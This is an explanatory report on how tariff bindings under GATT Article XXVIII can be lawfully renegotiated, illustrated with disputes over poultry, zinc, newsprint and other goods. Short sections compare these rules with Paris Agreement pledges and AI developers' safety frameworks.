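# Making commitments hard to weaken: tariff renegotiation, climate pledges and AI safety frameworks

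## What it means to weaken a commitment lawfully

Governments and companies often promise in public to limit what they will do later. A finance ministry caps a customs duty, a country sets an emissions target, or an artificial intelligence (AI) developer promises not to release a dangerous model without safeguards. When circumstances change, some want to do less than they promised. They can break the promise, which is breach, or lawfully change it so that it demands less, which is weakening. The law on weakening is separate from the law on breach.

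International trade law has had written rules on weakening commitments since the 1940s. Climate negotiators agreed on much softer terms in 2015. AI developers, whose safety policies date only from 2023, mostly set their own rules for weakening them.

### The tariff promise

A tariff binding is a government's promise to the other members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) not to charge more than a stated duty on a product. Each promise, which trade negotiators call a concession, is listed in the government's schedule, a table that forms part of the treaty. The rules come from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947, which WTO members carried over into their own agreement in 1994. Article II, as printed in GATT's *The Text of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (1986), exempts imports from ordinary customs duties above the scheduled figure. That figure is a ceiling,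 and the duty actually charged, called the applied rate, may be well below it. The WTO's handbook on reading the schedules gives the example of Brazil, which bound its duty on re-treaded tyres and re-treading strips at 35% but charged 14% or 16% in 2006, so it could have doubled those duties without weakening its commitment.

The most-favoured-nation (MFN) rule, in Article I, obliges each member to give every other member the best tariff treatment it gives to any country. The main exceptions are for free-trade areas and for preferences to developing countries. Under the MFN rule, a tariff ceiling that a government negotiated with one exporting country also protects exporters in all the other members, so changing it can hurt countries that took no part in the negotiation.

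### Four ways to charge 15%

Suppose a government has bound its duty on bicycles at 5%, charges 5%, and now wants 15%.

A government that has promised to charge a tariff of no more than 5% breaches that commitment if it starts charging 15% without changing its schedule, or if it reaches the same total by adding an import surcharge to the old duty. Any member may complain, including those that took no part in the original bargain. Under Article XXIII of GATT, the member governments, acting jointly, could investigate, recommend a remedy and, if they thought the matter serious enough, authorise the injured countries to suspend concessions of their own. WTO members now follow that procedure under a separate agreement on dispute settlement. The promised limit stays at 5% throughout, and the government remains in breach until it returns to that limit.

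A temporary escape clause lets a government suspend a promise without breaking the rules. In trade law this is called a safeguard, and it is governed by Article XIX and the WTO's *Agreement on Safeguards*. The government must first investigate, give importers and exporters a chance to present evidence, and publish a report. The report must find that bicycle imports have increased and that the increase has caused, or threatens to cause, serious injury to domestic makers, which the agreement defines as "a significant overall impairment in the position of a domestic industry". The government may then charge 15% for up to four years, or up to eight if it shows that the industry still needs protection and is adjusting. The US International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide* gives the limit for developing countries as ten years. The government must relax any safeguard lasting more than a year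 in steps. It must then generally wait as long as the first safeguard lasted, and at least two years, before imposing another on bicycles.

The government is supposed to try to make up foreign bicycle makers' losses with trade compensation. If talks produce no agreement within 30 days, the exporting countries may suspend concessions of roughly equal value, but not during the safeguard's first three years if imports rose in absolute terms and the safeguard otherwise follows the rules. When the safeguard ends, the tariff ceiling returns to 5%.

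A waiver has a similar effect but leaves the decision to the other members. Under the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, three-fourths of the members may release a government from an obligation in exceptional circumstances. The decision must state when the waiver ends, and each year the members review any waiver that lasts longer than one year.

A government that wants a permanent 15% duty on bicycles has to change its tariff schedule. Under Article XXVIII, it negotiates with the countries that have the largest stake in the bicycle binding and typically offers them lower duties on something else. If they refuse, it may raise the duty anyway, and they may then withdraw concessions of about the same value. The government does not have to prove injury to its bicycle makers, and the new ceiling has no expiry date. A 15% duty then complies with the revised commitment. Of the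 four acts, only this one counts as weakening.

On the wording of the treaty, a government can change any one of its tariff ceilings if it accepts the consequences, but the rule that governments must respect their ceilings is close to unalterable. That rule is in Article II, and an amendment to Article II takes effect only when every WTO member accepts it. According to the WTO handbook, the unanimity rule also means that nobody can alter a line of any schedule without the approval of the whole membership. But Article XXX of GATT, on amendments, makes an exception "where provision for modification is made elsewhere", and Article XXVIII is such a provision.

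Finally, the government can leave the WTO. Any member may withdraw on six months' notice to the Director-General, according to the International Trade Administration, and the 1947 treaty had the same notice period. The bicycle promise then lapses, along with every other promise the government made or received. Its exporters lose the protection of the MFN rule, and under Article XXVII the remaining members may withdraw the concessions they first negotiated with it. No government would leave over bicycles alone, but one might if it objected to the treaty as a whole.

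An importer pays 15% in all these cases. Exporting countries can also respond to a breach, a safeguard or a failed renegotiation in much the same way, by raising duties on goods from the country that raised its tariff. The cases differ in who needs permission and in how much of the original commitment remains. The injured countries need authorisation before they retaliate against a breach, but after a failed renegotiation they need only give thirty days' written notice and act within six months. The government that raised the duty after a failed renegotiation has done nothing unlawful.

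### Climate pledges and AI safety frameworks

In climate law, the closest equivalent to a tariff binding is the nationally determined contribution (NDC), the pledge that each party to the Paris Agreement writes for itself. The agreement, adopted under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), requires every party to submit a new NDC every five years, informed by the results of a "global stocktake" of collective progress. Under the earlier Kyoto Protocol of 1997, developed countries instead negotiated legally binding emission limits with one another. According to Bodansky's *Paris Agreement* (2021), a party must now prepare, communicate and maintain its NDC, account for it, and pursue domestic measures aimed at meeting it, but it has no obligation to achieve it. A country that takes such measures therefore does not breach the agreement merely by missing its target.

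A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and which safeguards it then applies. The research organisation METR proposed the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve developers with such a policy, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. A typical framework sets a threshold, such as the point where a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use biological or chemical weapons, and ties stronger protections to it. Eight of the twelve also state conditions under which the developer would halt development. Most began as voluntary commitments, but California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) now requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework and comply with it.

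### Four rules on weakening

For any of these commitments, a lawmaker or a treaty negotiator can choose among four rules about lowering it.

A party may be free to weaken its commitment. AI safety frameworks come closest to this. All twelve in METR's review provide for updates, and the developer that made the promise also revises it, subject to its own procedures and any requirements the law now adds. Trade law also allows some freedom. A government may raise or lower its applied duty as it likes below the agreed ceiling, and a rich country that voluntarily grants a tariff preference to poorer ones may withdraw it.

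A party may have to give something up to weaken its commitment. In the best-developed example, a government that renegotiates a tariff binding either gives its partners something of similar value or loses concessions of similar value from them.

The other parties may expect a party not to weaken its commitment. Under the Paris Agreement's progression provision, for example, each new NDC "will represent a progression" beyond the current one. Bodansky classes this as a normative expectation rather than a legal obligation.

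The rule may also forbid weakening, as three kinds of clause in trade and investment agreements do. Governments mostly write these clauses for subjects such as labour and environmental standards or access for foreign investors, but the bicycle duty shows how they differ. A non-regression clause forbids lowering a standard below a stated level, often only where the lowering affects trade or investment. A standstill clause sets the limit at the level in force on the day of signature, so a government that signed while charging 5% could never go above 5%. Under a ratchet clause, if the government later cut its duty to 3% of its own accord, 3% would become the new limit, whereas an ordinary WTO binding would let it return to 5% immediately.

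The word "ratchet" is also used more loosely, which can mislead. The WTO handbook mentions the "ratchet effect" of tariff bindings, and Bodansky writes of an "ambition mechanism" meant to ratchet up climate pledges. Neither is a ratchet clause, because a government can reverse a tariff binding if it compensates, and the climate mechanism works by review and expectation.

A more binding commitment is not always harder to weaken lawfully. A tariff binding is hard law, but a government may still withdraw it by compensating its trading partners. A country has no legal duty to reach its NDC target, yet the other parties expect its next target to be higher. A developer under SB 53 has a legal duty to follow its framework, but it wrote that framework itself.

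### Why the rule on weakening matters

A government that wants out of its 5% promise will take the easiest way available. Breach may carry heavy consequences, but they protect nobody if another way out is easier. Suppose WTO members could change their schedules by posting a notice. A government that wanted 15% would post the notice in the morning and raise the duty that afternoon, without committing a breach. Its compliance record would be perfect, but a foreign bicycle maker couldn't use that record to predict next year's duty.

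Exact figures are worth having because they make a breach easy to prove, but they don't stop a party from replacing one exact figure with another. A party that can easily rewrite a precise promise never needs to break it. Laws that require a company to follow its own policy have the same problem. A company that departs from its policy breaks the law, but these laws do much less to constrain a company that revises the policy first.

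Tariff bindings avoid the problem because other countries partly determine the consequences of changing them. The WTO handbook argues that bindings are credible because trading partners can respond in kind whichever party governs at home, and because bindings often outlast the governments that made them. It adds that foreign investors may therefore ask for a smaller risk premium. This is the WTO's account of its own system, and it supports the point about investors more with argument than with measurement, but the mechanism is plausible and does not depend on anyone's goodwill.

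Making a commitment as hard as possible to weaken has risks. If renegotiating is too hard, a government may use a safeguard, break the promise or, in the extreme, leave the agreement. It may also promise less at the start. According to a 1999 WTO study cited in the handbook, Kenya's average bound duty on farm products was 100%, while its average applied duty was 16.7%. Bangladesh's averages were 188.3% and 25.1%. The handbook traces such gaps to the Uruguay Round, the negotiations that ended in 1994, which let many developing countries set high ceilings on farm products that had no earlier binding, instead of cutting their tariffs. The figures are therefore not evidence that governments set high ceilings because they feared being locked in, but they do show how much room a government can leave itself to raise tariffs without weakening its promise.

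It can also be hard to tell whether a commitment has become weaker. A bicycle duty is easy to compare, since 15 is more than 5, although even here Article II had to forbid governments to change how they value imports in ways that impair a concession. Climate pledges are harder to compare. Some pledges that countries made under the Copenhagen Accord of 2009 were, by Bodansky's account, too vague for outsiders to understand, and negotiators later set rules on the information a pledge must contain. Safety frameworks are harder still, because they consist mostly of prose. In one revision a developer might raise a capability threshold, drop a test and tighten its security against theft. Whether the result is weaker overall is a matter of judgement, so a rule that forbids weakening, or requires something in return for it, needs somebody with the standing to decide.

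## How a tariff binding is renegotiated

A government that wants to raise a tariff ceiling mostly settles the terms with the countries that are its main suppliers, in the talks that Article XXVIII of GATT requires. Outsiders get involved mainly when the two sides ask for a valuation or when one side complains about the other's valuation.

The first version of Article XXVIII, in 1947, froze the tariff schedules until 1951. Governments postponed that date several times, eventually to 1958, but let one another reopen individual items case by case. They rewrote the article in 1954–55, and the new text took effect in October 1957. The Uruguay Round added an Understanding on how to interpret it. According to the WTO's *Article XXVIII Modification of Schedules*, a chapter of its index to GATT's records, one reason the 1947 drafters gave for letting governments take back single items was that it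 gave them "an alternative to complete withdrawal from the Agreement".

### Three ways to open talks

A tariff ceiling is fixed for three years at a time. Under paragraph 1, a government may change a ceiling on the first day of each new period, and any ceiling it doesn't change stays in force for another three years. The first period began on 1 January 1958, so if the cycle is unbroken, the next begins on 1 January 2027. The government has to notify the other members between six and three months ahead, which for 2027 meant roughly July to September 2026. Only its legal obligation has to change on the first day of the period. If it delays raising the duty, it may delay its compensation for the same length of time.

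A government that cannot wait may ask the membership, under paragraph 4, for authority to negotiate "in special circumstances". Members have avoided defining that phrase. In a 1973 debate, one speaker warned that a strict definition would push governments towards paragraph 5, which requires no reason. The members must answer the request within 30 days, and talks over one product or a handful should normally finish within 60 days. The members must grant requests from countries that depend on a few primary commodities and need tariffs to raise revenue or diversify their economies, unless the change would threaten the stability of the schedules or unduly disturb trade.

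If talks under paragraph 4 fail, the government may refer the matter to the members, who try to bring about a settlement. If that also fails, the government may go ahead unless the members find that it "unreasonably failed to offer adequate compensation". The members can therefore block a change under paragraph 4 by refusing to authorise the talks or by making that finding. They have no such power over changes under paragraphs 1 and 5. Up to 1994, only the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union (EU), had referred a failed negotiation to the members. In 1992 it was renegotiating its duty-free bindings on oilseeds. Its own subsidies to producers had impaired the value of those bindings, and it asked the members how to measure the impairment. They reached no consensus, and the Community worked out a compromise directly with the United States.

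Before a three-year period starts, paragraph 5 lets a government reserve the right to renegotiate at any time during that period. The reservation covers its whole schedule, because governments agreed in 1955 that nobody could reserve the right for selected items. In exchange, during the same three years, the other members may reopen any concession they initially negotiated with that government. Many governments make the reservation with no particular change in mind.

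### Who negotiates and who is only consulted

Suppose the government with the 5% ceiling on bicycles first agreed to it decades ago in a bargain with country A. Today A supplies only 8% of that government's bicycle imports, while country B supplies 45% and country C 15%. Country D supplies 3%, but D is small, and these sales make up a larger share of its total exports than of any other country's.

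Country A holds an initial negotiating right because it struck the original bargain. Country B has a principal supplying interest, the status of the leading exporter, because it now sells more bicycles in this market than A does. C also outsells A, but an interpretative note limits the status to one country, or to two when their shares are nearly equal. Country D also has a principal supplying interest, under a rule that governments added in 1994 to give small and medium-sized exporters more say. The government must negotiate with A, B and D, but it need only consult C, which has a "substantial interest". No text defines that term precisely, but in 1985 GATT's tariff committee heard that members generally applied a threshold of 10% of imports. Exporters below that threshold have no right to negotiate or be consulted unless they hold an initial negotiating right or a principal supplying interest.

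The members formally decide which countries hold which status. In practice, an exporting country sends a written claim to the government seeking the change within 90 days of seeing that government's import statistics. If the government accepts the claim, the matter is settled. If not, the exporting country can take its case to the members. The drafters gave members the power to decide status in 1947 so that countries with a remote interest could not hold up a change.

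It is sometimes hard to tell which country originally negotiated a tariff ceiling. From the 1960s governments cut tariffs by a general formula, so no single country had negotiated the ceiling on a given product. The members decided to treat the principal supplier at the time of any renegotiation as the initial negotiator for those ceilings, an arrangement they called floating rights. Anwarul Hoda, in *Tariff Negotiations and Renegotiations under the GATT and the WTO*, notes that they made no such decision for the Uruguay Round concessions. He also describes governments using initial negotiating rights in bargaining, granting one to reward a partner for an important concession.

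Market share is a convenient test, but it can shut out an exporter whose share is small because of trade barriers. The notes to Article XXVIII credit a country with the share it would have had without discriminatory import quotas, but they do not mention health rules. In 2006, as the Third World Network reports, the EU negotiated with Brazil and Thailand under paragraph 5 and replaced its ordinary duties on three kinds of poultry product with tariff-rate quotas, which charge a low duty up to a set quantity and a higher one beyond it. The EU did not consult China, which it considered to lack a substantial interest. After some health measures expired, China came to supply half the EU market in two tariff lines. China complained, and in 2017 a WTO panel upheld its case only for those two lines, on the narrow ground that the EU should have considered the increase when it shared out the quota.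 *Getting Your Ducks in a Row*, a paper on the dispute, argues that the panel should have weighed a broader range of evidence about China's interest. Otherwise an importing country can use a quota to keep a growing exporter from ever reaching the share that would give it a say. The objection has force because the test measures past sales, and a quota limits the sales that a later test would count.

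### What the government offers

Under procedures that GATT's members adopted in 1980, the government's notice lists each tariff line it wants to change, the countries that first negotiated it, and three years of import figures by country of origin. With the notice, or soon after it, the government tells A, B and D what it will offer them. It then negotiates with each of them separately and in secret, so that traders do not learn of tariff changes early. After each negotiation, the two governments send a joint letter to the secretariat, and when all the negotiations are complete, the government sends a final report. The procedures are guidelines, and the chairman of the committee that recommended them pointed out that they repeatedly use the word "should".

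Under paragraph 2, the parties "shall endeavour to maintain a general level" of concessions "not less favourable to trade" than before. This obliges them only to try. Because the duty concerns the general level, the government can compensate for a higher bicycle ceiling by lowering its ceiling on another product, such as shoes. Country B's shoemakers would then gain while its bicycle makers would still lose, and Article XXVIII leaves B's government to decide whether it can accept that. Under the MFN rule, the lower shoe duty also applies to every other member. Under the 1994 Understanding, countries with a principal supplying interest in bicycles normally receive initial negotiating rights over the shoe ceiling, so the government would have to negotiate with them again before raising that ceiling.

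If A, B and D accept the offer, the new bicycle ceiling stands. C, which the government only consulted, may still withdraw concessions of its own if it is dissatisfied. If the government can't agree with A, B and D, it may raise the ceiling anyway, and all four countries may then withdraw "substantially equivalent concessions" that they initially negotiated with it. Within the six-month limit, they need only give notice and don't need anyone's approval, as the legal adviser to GATT's Director-General confirmed in 1988.

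### Why the drafters called it a negotiation in reverse

In Geneva in 1947, an early draft let an injured country suspend its concessions "to the trade of" the country that had raised its duty. When a speaker asked whether this meant discrimination against that country, the answer was no, because the procedure was "so to speak, a negotiation in reverse". Two governments in an ordinary tariff negotiation exchange lower ceilings, which the MFN rule extends to all members, so when each government withdraws its ceiling, all members lose the benefit of both. The drafters contrasted this with the article on breach, under which members could authorise measures against a single country. They replaced "suspend" with "withdraw" and agreed that nothing in the procedure should interfere with the MFN rule. They wanted the response to restore the balance between the schedules, not to punish.

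A withdrawal can therefore hurt countries that had no part in the dispute. Suppose B had negotiated a 4% ceiling on its cheese tariff with the government that is now renegotiating its bicycle tariff. If B cancels the ceiling and starts charging 12%, it must charge the same on cheese from every other WTO member, except those with preferential access, so their cheese exporters lose business too.

Retaliating governments try to avoid this by choosing goods that come mostly from the country they want to reach. When the United States was preparing to withdraw concessions from the Community over poultry in 1963, the State Department's *Circular Telegram 1053 to Bonn, December 11* explained how officials picked products that would affect West Germany. Withdrawing the concession on photographic papers, worth $2.7 million in trade, would have hurt Belgium and countries outside the Community too much.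 Stainless steel cloth, worth $2.1 million, also involved outside countries, as well as American defence purchases. Officials needed $10.4 million in all, and none of the 16 other items amounted to $2 million, so they chose trucks. A government can still aim at one country under MFN treatment, but only some products let it do so without also hurting others.

Third countries may also have claims. In 1990 an arbitrator considered whether Canada could still withdraw concessions over a wheat dispute dating from its talks with the Community in 1960–62. The six-month limit had long passed, but the arbitrator found that a 1962 agreement between the two had preserved Canada's rights. The arbitrator added that the limit exists partly to protect third countries, and that Canada would have to compensate any third country with negotiating rights over the products affected by a withdrawal. In 1947 a speaker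 had preferred that the rules stop at the countermeasure and leave the members to sort out any unfairness. On the arbitrator's reading, the countermeasure is itself a change to a tariff schedule, and others can claim compensation for it.

### Estimating what a ceiling is worth

The drafters of 1947 expected to measure an equivalent withdrawal by what a country had originally given in return for the concession. In notes added in 1955, governments instead used the conditions of trade at the time of the change, and said that a government should not have to provide compensation, or face retaliation, greater than the change it makes. A country that gave little in return for another country's tariff ceiling decades ago may therefore be entitled to substantial compensation if its exports of the product have since grown.

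There is no official formula for an ordinary tariff increase. In 1988 GATT's legal adviser told members that negotiators normally started with imports over the previous three years, looking at both the trend and the average. They then considered the size of the tariff increase and estimated how strongly the product's sales respond to price (its price elasticity). GATT's members had twice concluded that firm rules were impossible and that negotiators had to work out each case individually.

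Suppose bicycle imports over the last three years were worth $160 million, $200 million and $240 million. Raising the duty from 5% to 15% would add about 9.5% to the price including duty, if foreign makers do not cut their own prices. If buyers purchase 2% less for each 1% rise in price, imports would fall by about 19%. The lost sales would be $38 million a year based on the three-year average of $200 million, or $53 million based on the $280 million expected next year if the trend continues. The exporting countries will prefer the second figure, and they can also dispute the assumed response to price, which nobody can observe directly.

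### The formula for a new quota

Governments did agree on a formula for compensation in one case, when a government replaces an unlimited concession with a tariff-rate quota, keeping the old duty for a limited quantity of imports and charging more on the rest. If it sets the quota at the current level of trade, exporters lose the chance to sell more on the old terms, even though the government can claim to have harmed nobody. Paragraph 6 of the WTO's *Understanding on the Interpretation of Article XXVIII* therefore requires compensation for future trade.

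Compensation is based on the amount by which "future trade prospects" exceed the quota. Those prospects are the larger of the results from two methods. Method (a) takes average annual imports over the most recent representative three-year period and increases them by their average annual growth rate or by 10%, whichever is greater. Method (b) takes the most recent year's imports and adds 10%.

Suppose imports in three successive years were 90, 100 and 110 thousand tonnes, and the new quota is 100 thousand. Method (a) increases the three-year average, 100 thousand, by the average annual growth rate. Imports grew by 11.1% and then 10%, or about 10.6% a year on average, so the result is 110.6 thousand. Method (b) adds 10% to the latest year's 110 thousand, giving 121 thousand. The larger result is used, so trade prospects are 121 thousand tonnes and compensation is based on the 21 thousand by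 which they exceed the quota. Only 10 thousand tonnes of the latest year's imports were above the quota. The table compares this case with two others that have the same quota.

| Imports over three years (thousand tonnes) | Method (a) | Method (b) | Basis for compensation | Latest imports above the quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 100, 110 | 110.6 | 121 | 21 | 10 |
| 110, 100, 90 | 110 | 99 | 10 | 0 |
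| 50, 100, 200 | 233 | 220 | 133 | 100 |

When imports are falling, as in the second row, the government owes some compensation even though the latest year's trade would fit inside the quota, because method (a) always adds at least 10%. Method (a) also gives the higher figure when imports are growing very fast.

The Understanding also caps compensation at what the government would owe for withdrawing the concession completely. The cap matters when the quota is very small. With the imports in the first row and a quota of 5 thousand tonnes, the formula would give 116 thousand tonnes, more than the country imported in any of those three years.

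The formula gives a quantity of trade, but the parties still have to decide which concession on another product is worth 21 thousand tonnes of access. Some of those tonnes may also come in at the higher duty. Even so, agreeing on the quantity removes one of the larger sources of dispute, and it stops a government from treating a freeze at today's level as if it caused no loss.

### Exports that restrictions had held back: poultry, 1963

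The Community's six founding members replaced their separate tariffs with a common one. This ended West Germany's tariff binding on poultry, which American farmers had been selling there. GATT requires a customs union to follow the Article XXVIII procedures when it raises duties in this way, so the Community owed compensation. The two sides could not agree on the amount. According to Time's *Common Market Chicken Armistice*, the United States put its loss at $46 million a year and the Europeans at $19 million.

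They jointly asked GATT for a panel to put a dollar value on American poultry exports to West Germany as of 1 September 1960. The panel followed the usual practice of using the latest data available at that date, which covered the year from July 1959 to June 1960. But West Germany limited imports that year with quotas that discriminated between suppliers, so actual sales understated what the binding was worth. The panel therefore estimated what Americans would have sold without the quotas.

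The panel reasoned that American exporters would have had a larger share of the existing German market, and that Germans would have eaten more poultry once the cheaper American product could enter freely. It did not credit the United States with all the extra consumption, because other suppliers would have cut their prices and new producers were starting up in Europe. To divide the increase, the panel used each exporting country's share of the Swiss market, which was open and competitive, as a guide. It arrived at $26 million.

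That figure is much nearer the European claim than the American one, and well below the midpoint of $32.5 million, so the panel did not simply average the two claims. Its method depended on a comparison with one small neighbouring country, and its opinion was only advisory. Even so, the opinion gave the United States a much lower figure to work from than the $46 million package of withdrawals it had been planning before the panel reported.

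### A duty that rising prices had eroded: zinc, 1978

After the poultry case, in which it had removed a binding entirely, the Community's next major dispute over value was with Canada. The Community had bound its duties on unwrought lead and zinc at 1.32 units of account (its accounting currency) per 100 kilograms. In December 1974 it gave notice that it wanted to convert these specific duties into ad valorem duties, which are percentages of the price. It said that it was only expressing the old binding in a new form.

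A fixed charge per kilogram becomes a smaller percentage as the price rises, so the converted rate depended on which years' prices the Community used. It chose 1971–73, which gave 3.55% for zinc, and eventually offered 3.5% on both metals. Australia, whose main interest was lead, accepted. Canada cared more about zinc, whose price had since risen. It argued that using old prices would make the conversion an immediate tariff increase, and proposed 2%, based on 1974 prices. The Community's 3.55% implies an average import price for zinc of about 37 units per 100 kilograms, and Canada's 2% implies about 66.

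The Community introduced the 3.5% duties in January 1976. Canada then withdrew its tariff bindings on canned meats, liqueurs, vermouth and similar wines, and iron and steel wire. Trade in these goods was worth as much as all Canada's zinc exports to the Community, averaged over 1973–75. Canada did not change the duties it actually charged.

GATT's *Panel on Lead and Zinc* (1978) chose 1972–74 as the base period. Canada could not rely on 1974 alone, because a three-year period evened out price cycles and chance events. The Community could not leave 1974 out, because statistics for most of that year were available by June 1975, when the Community made its first formal offer. On the 1972–74 figures, the old zinc duty came to 2.64% of the price. The panel found that the Community should have bound the new duty at that rate or at the nearest half a percentage point (2.5%), instead of at 3.5%.

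Canada was therefore entitled to retaliate, but the panel found that it had gone too far by withdrawing concessions as if it had lost the zinc binding altogether. The Community had bound zinc again, though at too high a rate. The panel said the withdrawal should reflect actual damage, measured by the gap between the new rate and the percentage that the old duty had amounted to on Canadian zinc. Canada should also have given the Community credit for lead, where the new rate was lower than the percentage Canadian exporters had been paying.

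The panel calculated the correct zinc duty from the Community's imports from all countries, because using each supplier's own prices would have produced a different duty for each supplier, which GATT does not allow. It assessed the damage to Canada from Canadian trade only. Having set out this method, it declined to put a number on how much Canada could withdraw, because a binding was too complex to value. It said that Canada should restore its bindings as soon as the Community either lowered the zinc duty or made an equivalent concession on another product. Both governments now knew that Canada had withdrawn more than was lawful, but not by how much.

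### A concession that had grown in value: newsprint, 1984

Six years later Canada and the Community were in dispute again, this time over newsprint. The Community had promised to admit 1.5 million tonnes a year duty-free and to charge no more than 5.7% on the rest. The main users of this quota were the Nordic countries and others in the European Free Trade Association (EFTA). On 1 January 1984 free-trade agreements gave EFTA newsprint unlimited duty-free entry. The Community concluded that the remaining suppliers, mainly Canada, did not need the full 1.5 million tonnes, so it opened a quota of 500,000 tonnes for the year.

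GATT's *Panel on Newsprint* (1984) sets out both sides' arguments. The Community argued that Canada had never supplied more than a quarter of the Community's newsprint imports since 1975. A quarter of the 1.5 million tonne quota was 375,000 tonnes, so a quota of 500,000 tonnes would more than preserve Canada's position. Canadian exports to the Community had reached 690,000 tonnes, but the Community attributed about half of that to additional duty-free quotas that it had opened voluntarily and never promised to keep. Canada replied that it had made concessions in earlier negotiations in return for the right to compete for the full 1.5 million tonnes, and that mills had made costly investments in reliance on that right. Newsprint mills employed some 34,000 Canadians, and 22 of the 43 mills were in towns with no other industry.

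The panel held that the Community had broken Article II by cutting the quota on its own authority. The Community had argued that its discussions with Canada were in effect an Article XXVIII negotiation and that the formal procedure was unnecessary because the binding itself had not changed. The panel rejected this and told the Community to restore the full 1.5 million tonnes until it had renegotiated.

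The panel agreed with much of the Community's case about what Canada could expect from that renegotiation. Once EFTA producers stopped using the quota, it became far more valuable to other suppliers, especially Canada. Because this gain came from the Community's own decision to free EFTA trade, the panel concluded that the Community could negotiate some reduction "without payment of compensation". It did not say how large the reduction could be. It also ruled out the Community's fallback option of keeping the quota at 1.5 million tonnes and counting duty-free EFTA imports against it. The panel held that imports already entering duty-free under another agreement could not also use up the quota.

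The ruling separates the duty to negotiate from the duty to compensate. A government may owe its partners no compensation for a change because they will be no worse off than when it made the promise, but it has to negotiate that with them rather than decide it alone. The ruling also makes a change harder to value, because negotiators have to consider both how much trade it will affect and whether something else the government did had already raised the value of what it is now taking back. Governments can settle such a point in advance. When the Community first granted duty-free entry within the newsprint quota, in the 1960s, it thought Norway might join, so it added a footnote reducing the quota in proportion if a supplying country became a member. The concession had no equivalent footnote for free-trade agreements.

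The Community then notified GATT that it would renegotiate the quota under paragraph 5. By 1996, an agreement had set the quota at 650,000 tonnes, with 600,000 reserved for Canadian newsprint, according to the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 2016/96* (1996). That was less than half the original promise, but 150,000 tonnes more than the Community had tried to impose.

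## How renegotiation has worked in practice

Under GATT, governments made a total of about six requests a year to reopen their tariff bindings. The WTO's index to GATT's records lists 275 requests up to 1 January 1995, from 42 governments and customs unions. South Africa, Australia and New Zealand made 105 of them. All three exported mainly farm goods and minerals and protected their factories with tariffs, which may explain why they made so many requests.

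| Requests by | Paragraph 1 (start of a three-year period) | Paragraph 4 (special circumstances) | Paragraph 5 (reserved right) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 5 | 0 | 35 | 40 |
| Australia | 6 | 13 | 14 | 33 |
| New Zealand | 7 | 6 | 19 | 32 |
| United States | 5 | 8 | 7 | 20 |
| Canada | 4 | 5 | 9 | 18 |
| European Economic Community | 3 | 2 | 12 | 17 |
| All others | 48 | 30 | 37 | 115 |
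| Total | 78 | 64 | 133 | 275 |

Nearly half the requests used paragraph 5. Only four governments reserved their rights under it for 1958–60, but 37 did so for 1994–96.

One request can cover a single product or a government's entire schedule, so the total number of requests is a poor measure of how much governments weakened their commitments. In 1956 New Zealand reopened its binding on zinc oxides, which covered imports of about £39,000 a year, and negotiated only with Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. In 1960 Australia reopened bindings on goods worth about £300 million a year and negotiated with twelve countries. Czechoslovakia's 1978 request covered its whole schedule, but its purpose was to convert fixed charges into percentages of the price. The total also excludes the simplified renegotiations that accompanied the move to a new product classification in the 1980s, and those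 that follow when countries form or enlarge a customs union.

The list stops on the day the WTO was established. It is hard for outsiders to continue the count because governments' requests circulate as secret documents. Hoda's *Tariff Negotiations and Renegotiations under the GATT and the WTO*, which draws on the WTO's archives, covers renegotiations up to 1999. For later years, the evidence comes mainly from individual cases. Even for the GATT years, the index typically gives the negotiating partners and the trade involved, but not what compensation the government gave.

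### The truck duty that outlasted the poultry dispute

In January 1964 the United States withdrew concessions on trucks, brandy, potato starch and dextrin (a starch product used in glue) in response to the Community's poultry levies. The GATT panel had valued the lost trade at $26 million, and the four products together matched that amount. President Johnson's proclamation raised the duty on trucks from 8.5% to 25%. The Community kept its levies, so American poultry farmers did not get their market back.

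The United States later dropped the extra duties on the other three products but kept the one on light trucks, which was still 25% in 2025. It had aimed the duty at West Germany, but under the MFN rule the duty also applied to Japanese pickups, and American manufacturers came to value the protection. When the United States revised its free-trade agreement with South Korea in 2018, it persuaded Korea to accept the truck duty until 2041, twenty years longer than they had first agreed.

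Article XXVIII limits the size of a withdrawal but sets no end date for it. The panel's figure kept the American response in proportion to the poultry trade of 1960, but it could not limit how much truck trade the higher duty would block over the next sixty years. A government deciding whether to let talks fail therefore can't know how much trade its exporters will eventually lose, because the other side's producers may lobby to keep the retaliatory duty long after the original dispute.

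### Spanish maize and the Brexit quotas

Spain had bound its duties on maize and sorghum at 20%. When it joined the Community in 1986, it replaced them with the Community's much higher variable levies, which threatened a large American export market. The Community argued that Spain's cuts to its industrial duties already compensated exporters. The United States wanted access for its grain and threatened duties of 200% on European wine, cheese, gin and other products.

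The two sides settled in January 1987, before those duties took effect. The Community guaranteed that until the end of 1990 Spain would import 2 million tonnes of maize and 300,000 tonnes of sorghum a year from outside the Community, and it reduced some industrial duties. It then extended the grain quotas and eventually wrote them into its WTO schedule. The threat of withdrawal won back some of the injured exporters' own trade, which the actual withdrawal of 1964 had not done.

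Brexit raised a different problem, because the EU did not want to charge anyone a higher duty. It had promised tariff-rate quotas for a market that included the United Kingdom, and it proposed to split each quota with the UK according to past use. The total would stay the same, but exporters objected that they could no longer shift sales between the two markets. Suppose an exporter's quota of 100 tonnes were split into 60 for the EU and 40 for the UK. If British buyers later wanted 50 tonnes and EU buyers 50, the exporter could sell only 90 at the low duty.

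The EU opened Article XXVIII talks in 2018 and began applying the divided quotas in January 2021, before it had finished negotiating. *Council Decision (EU) 2021/650* approved the signing of an agreement with the United States in April 2021. *Council Decision (EU) 2023/2198* approved a similar agreement with Egypt only in October 2023. Settling the change with successive partners took more than five years, even though it left every total quota unchanged.

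### The EU's steel duties, 2025–26

From 2018 the EU protected its steelmakers with a safeguard. According to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/894* (2020), the safeguard set import quotas meant to preserve traditional trade and imposed a 25% duty on imports above them. It expired on 30 June 2026, but the industry's difficulties continued. European plants had used only 67% of their capacity in 2024, and the EU expected the world's surplus steelmaking capacity to keep growing.

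Governments had turned safeguards into permanent changes before. Greece first protected refrigerators under Article XIX, then renegotiated its tariff binding on them in 1960. Australia did the same for woollen cloth, linseed oil and some other goods in 1963.

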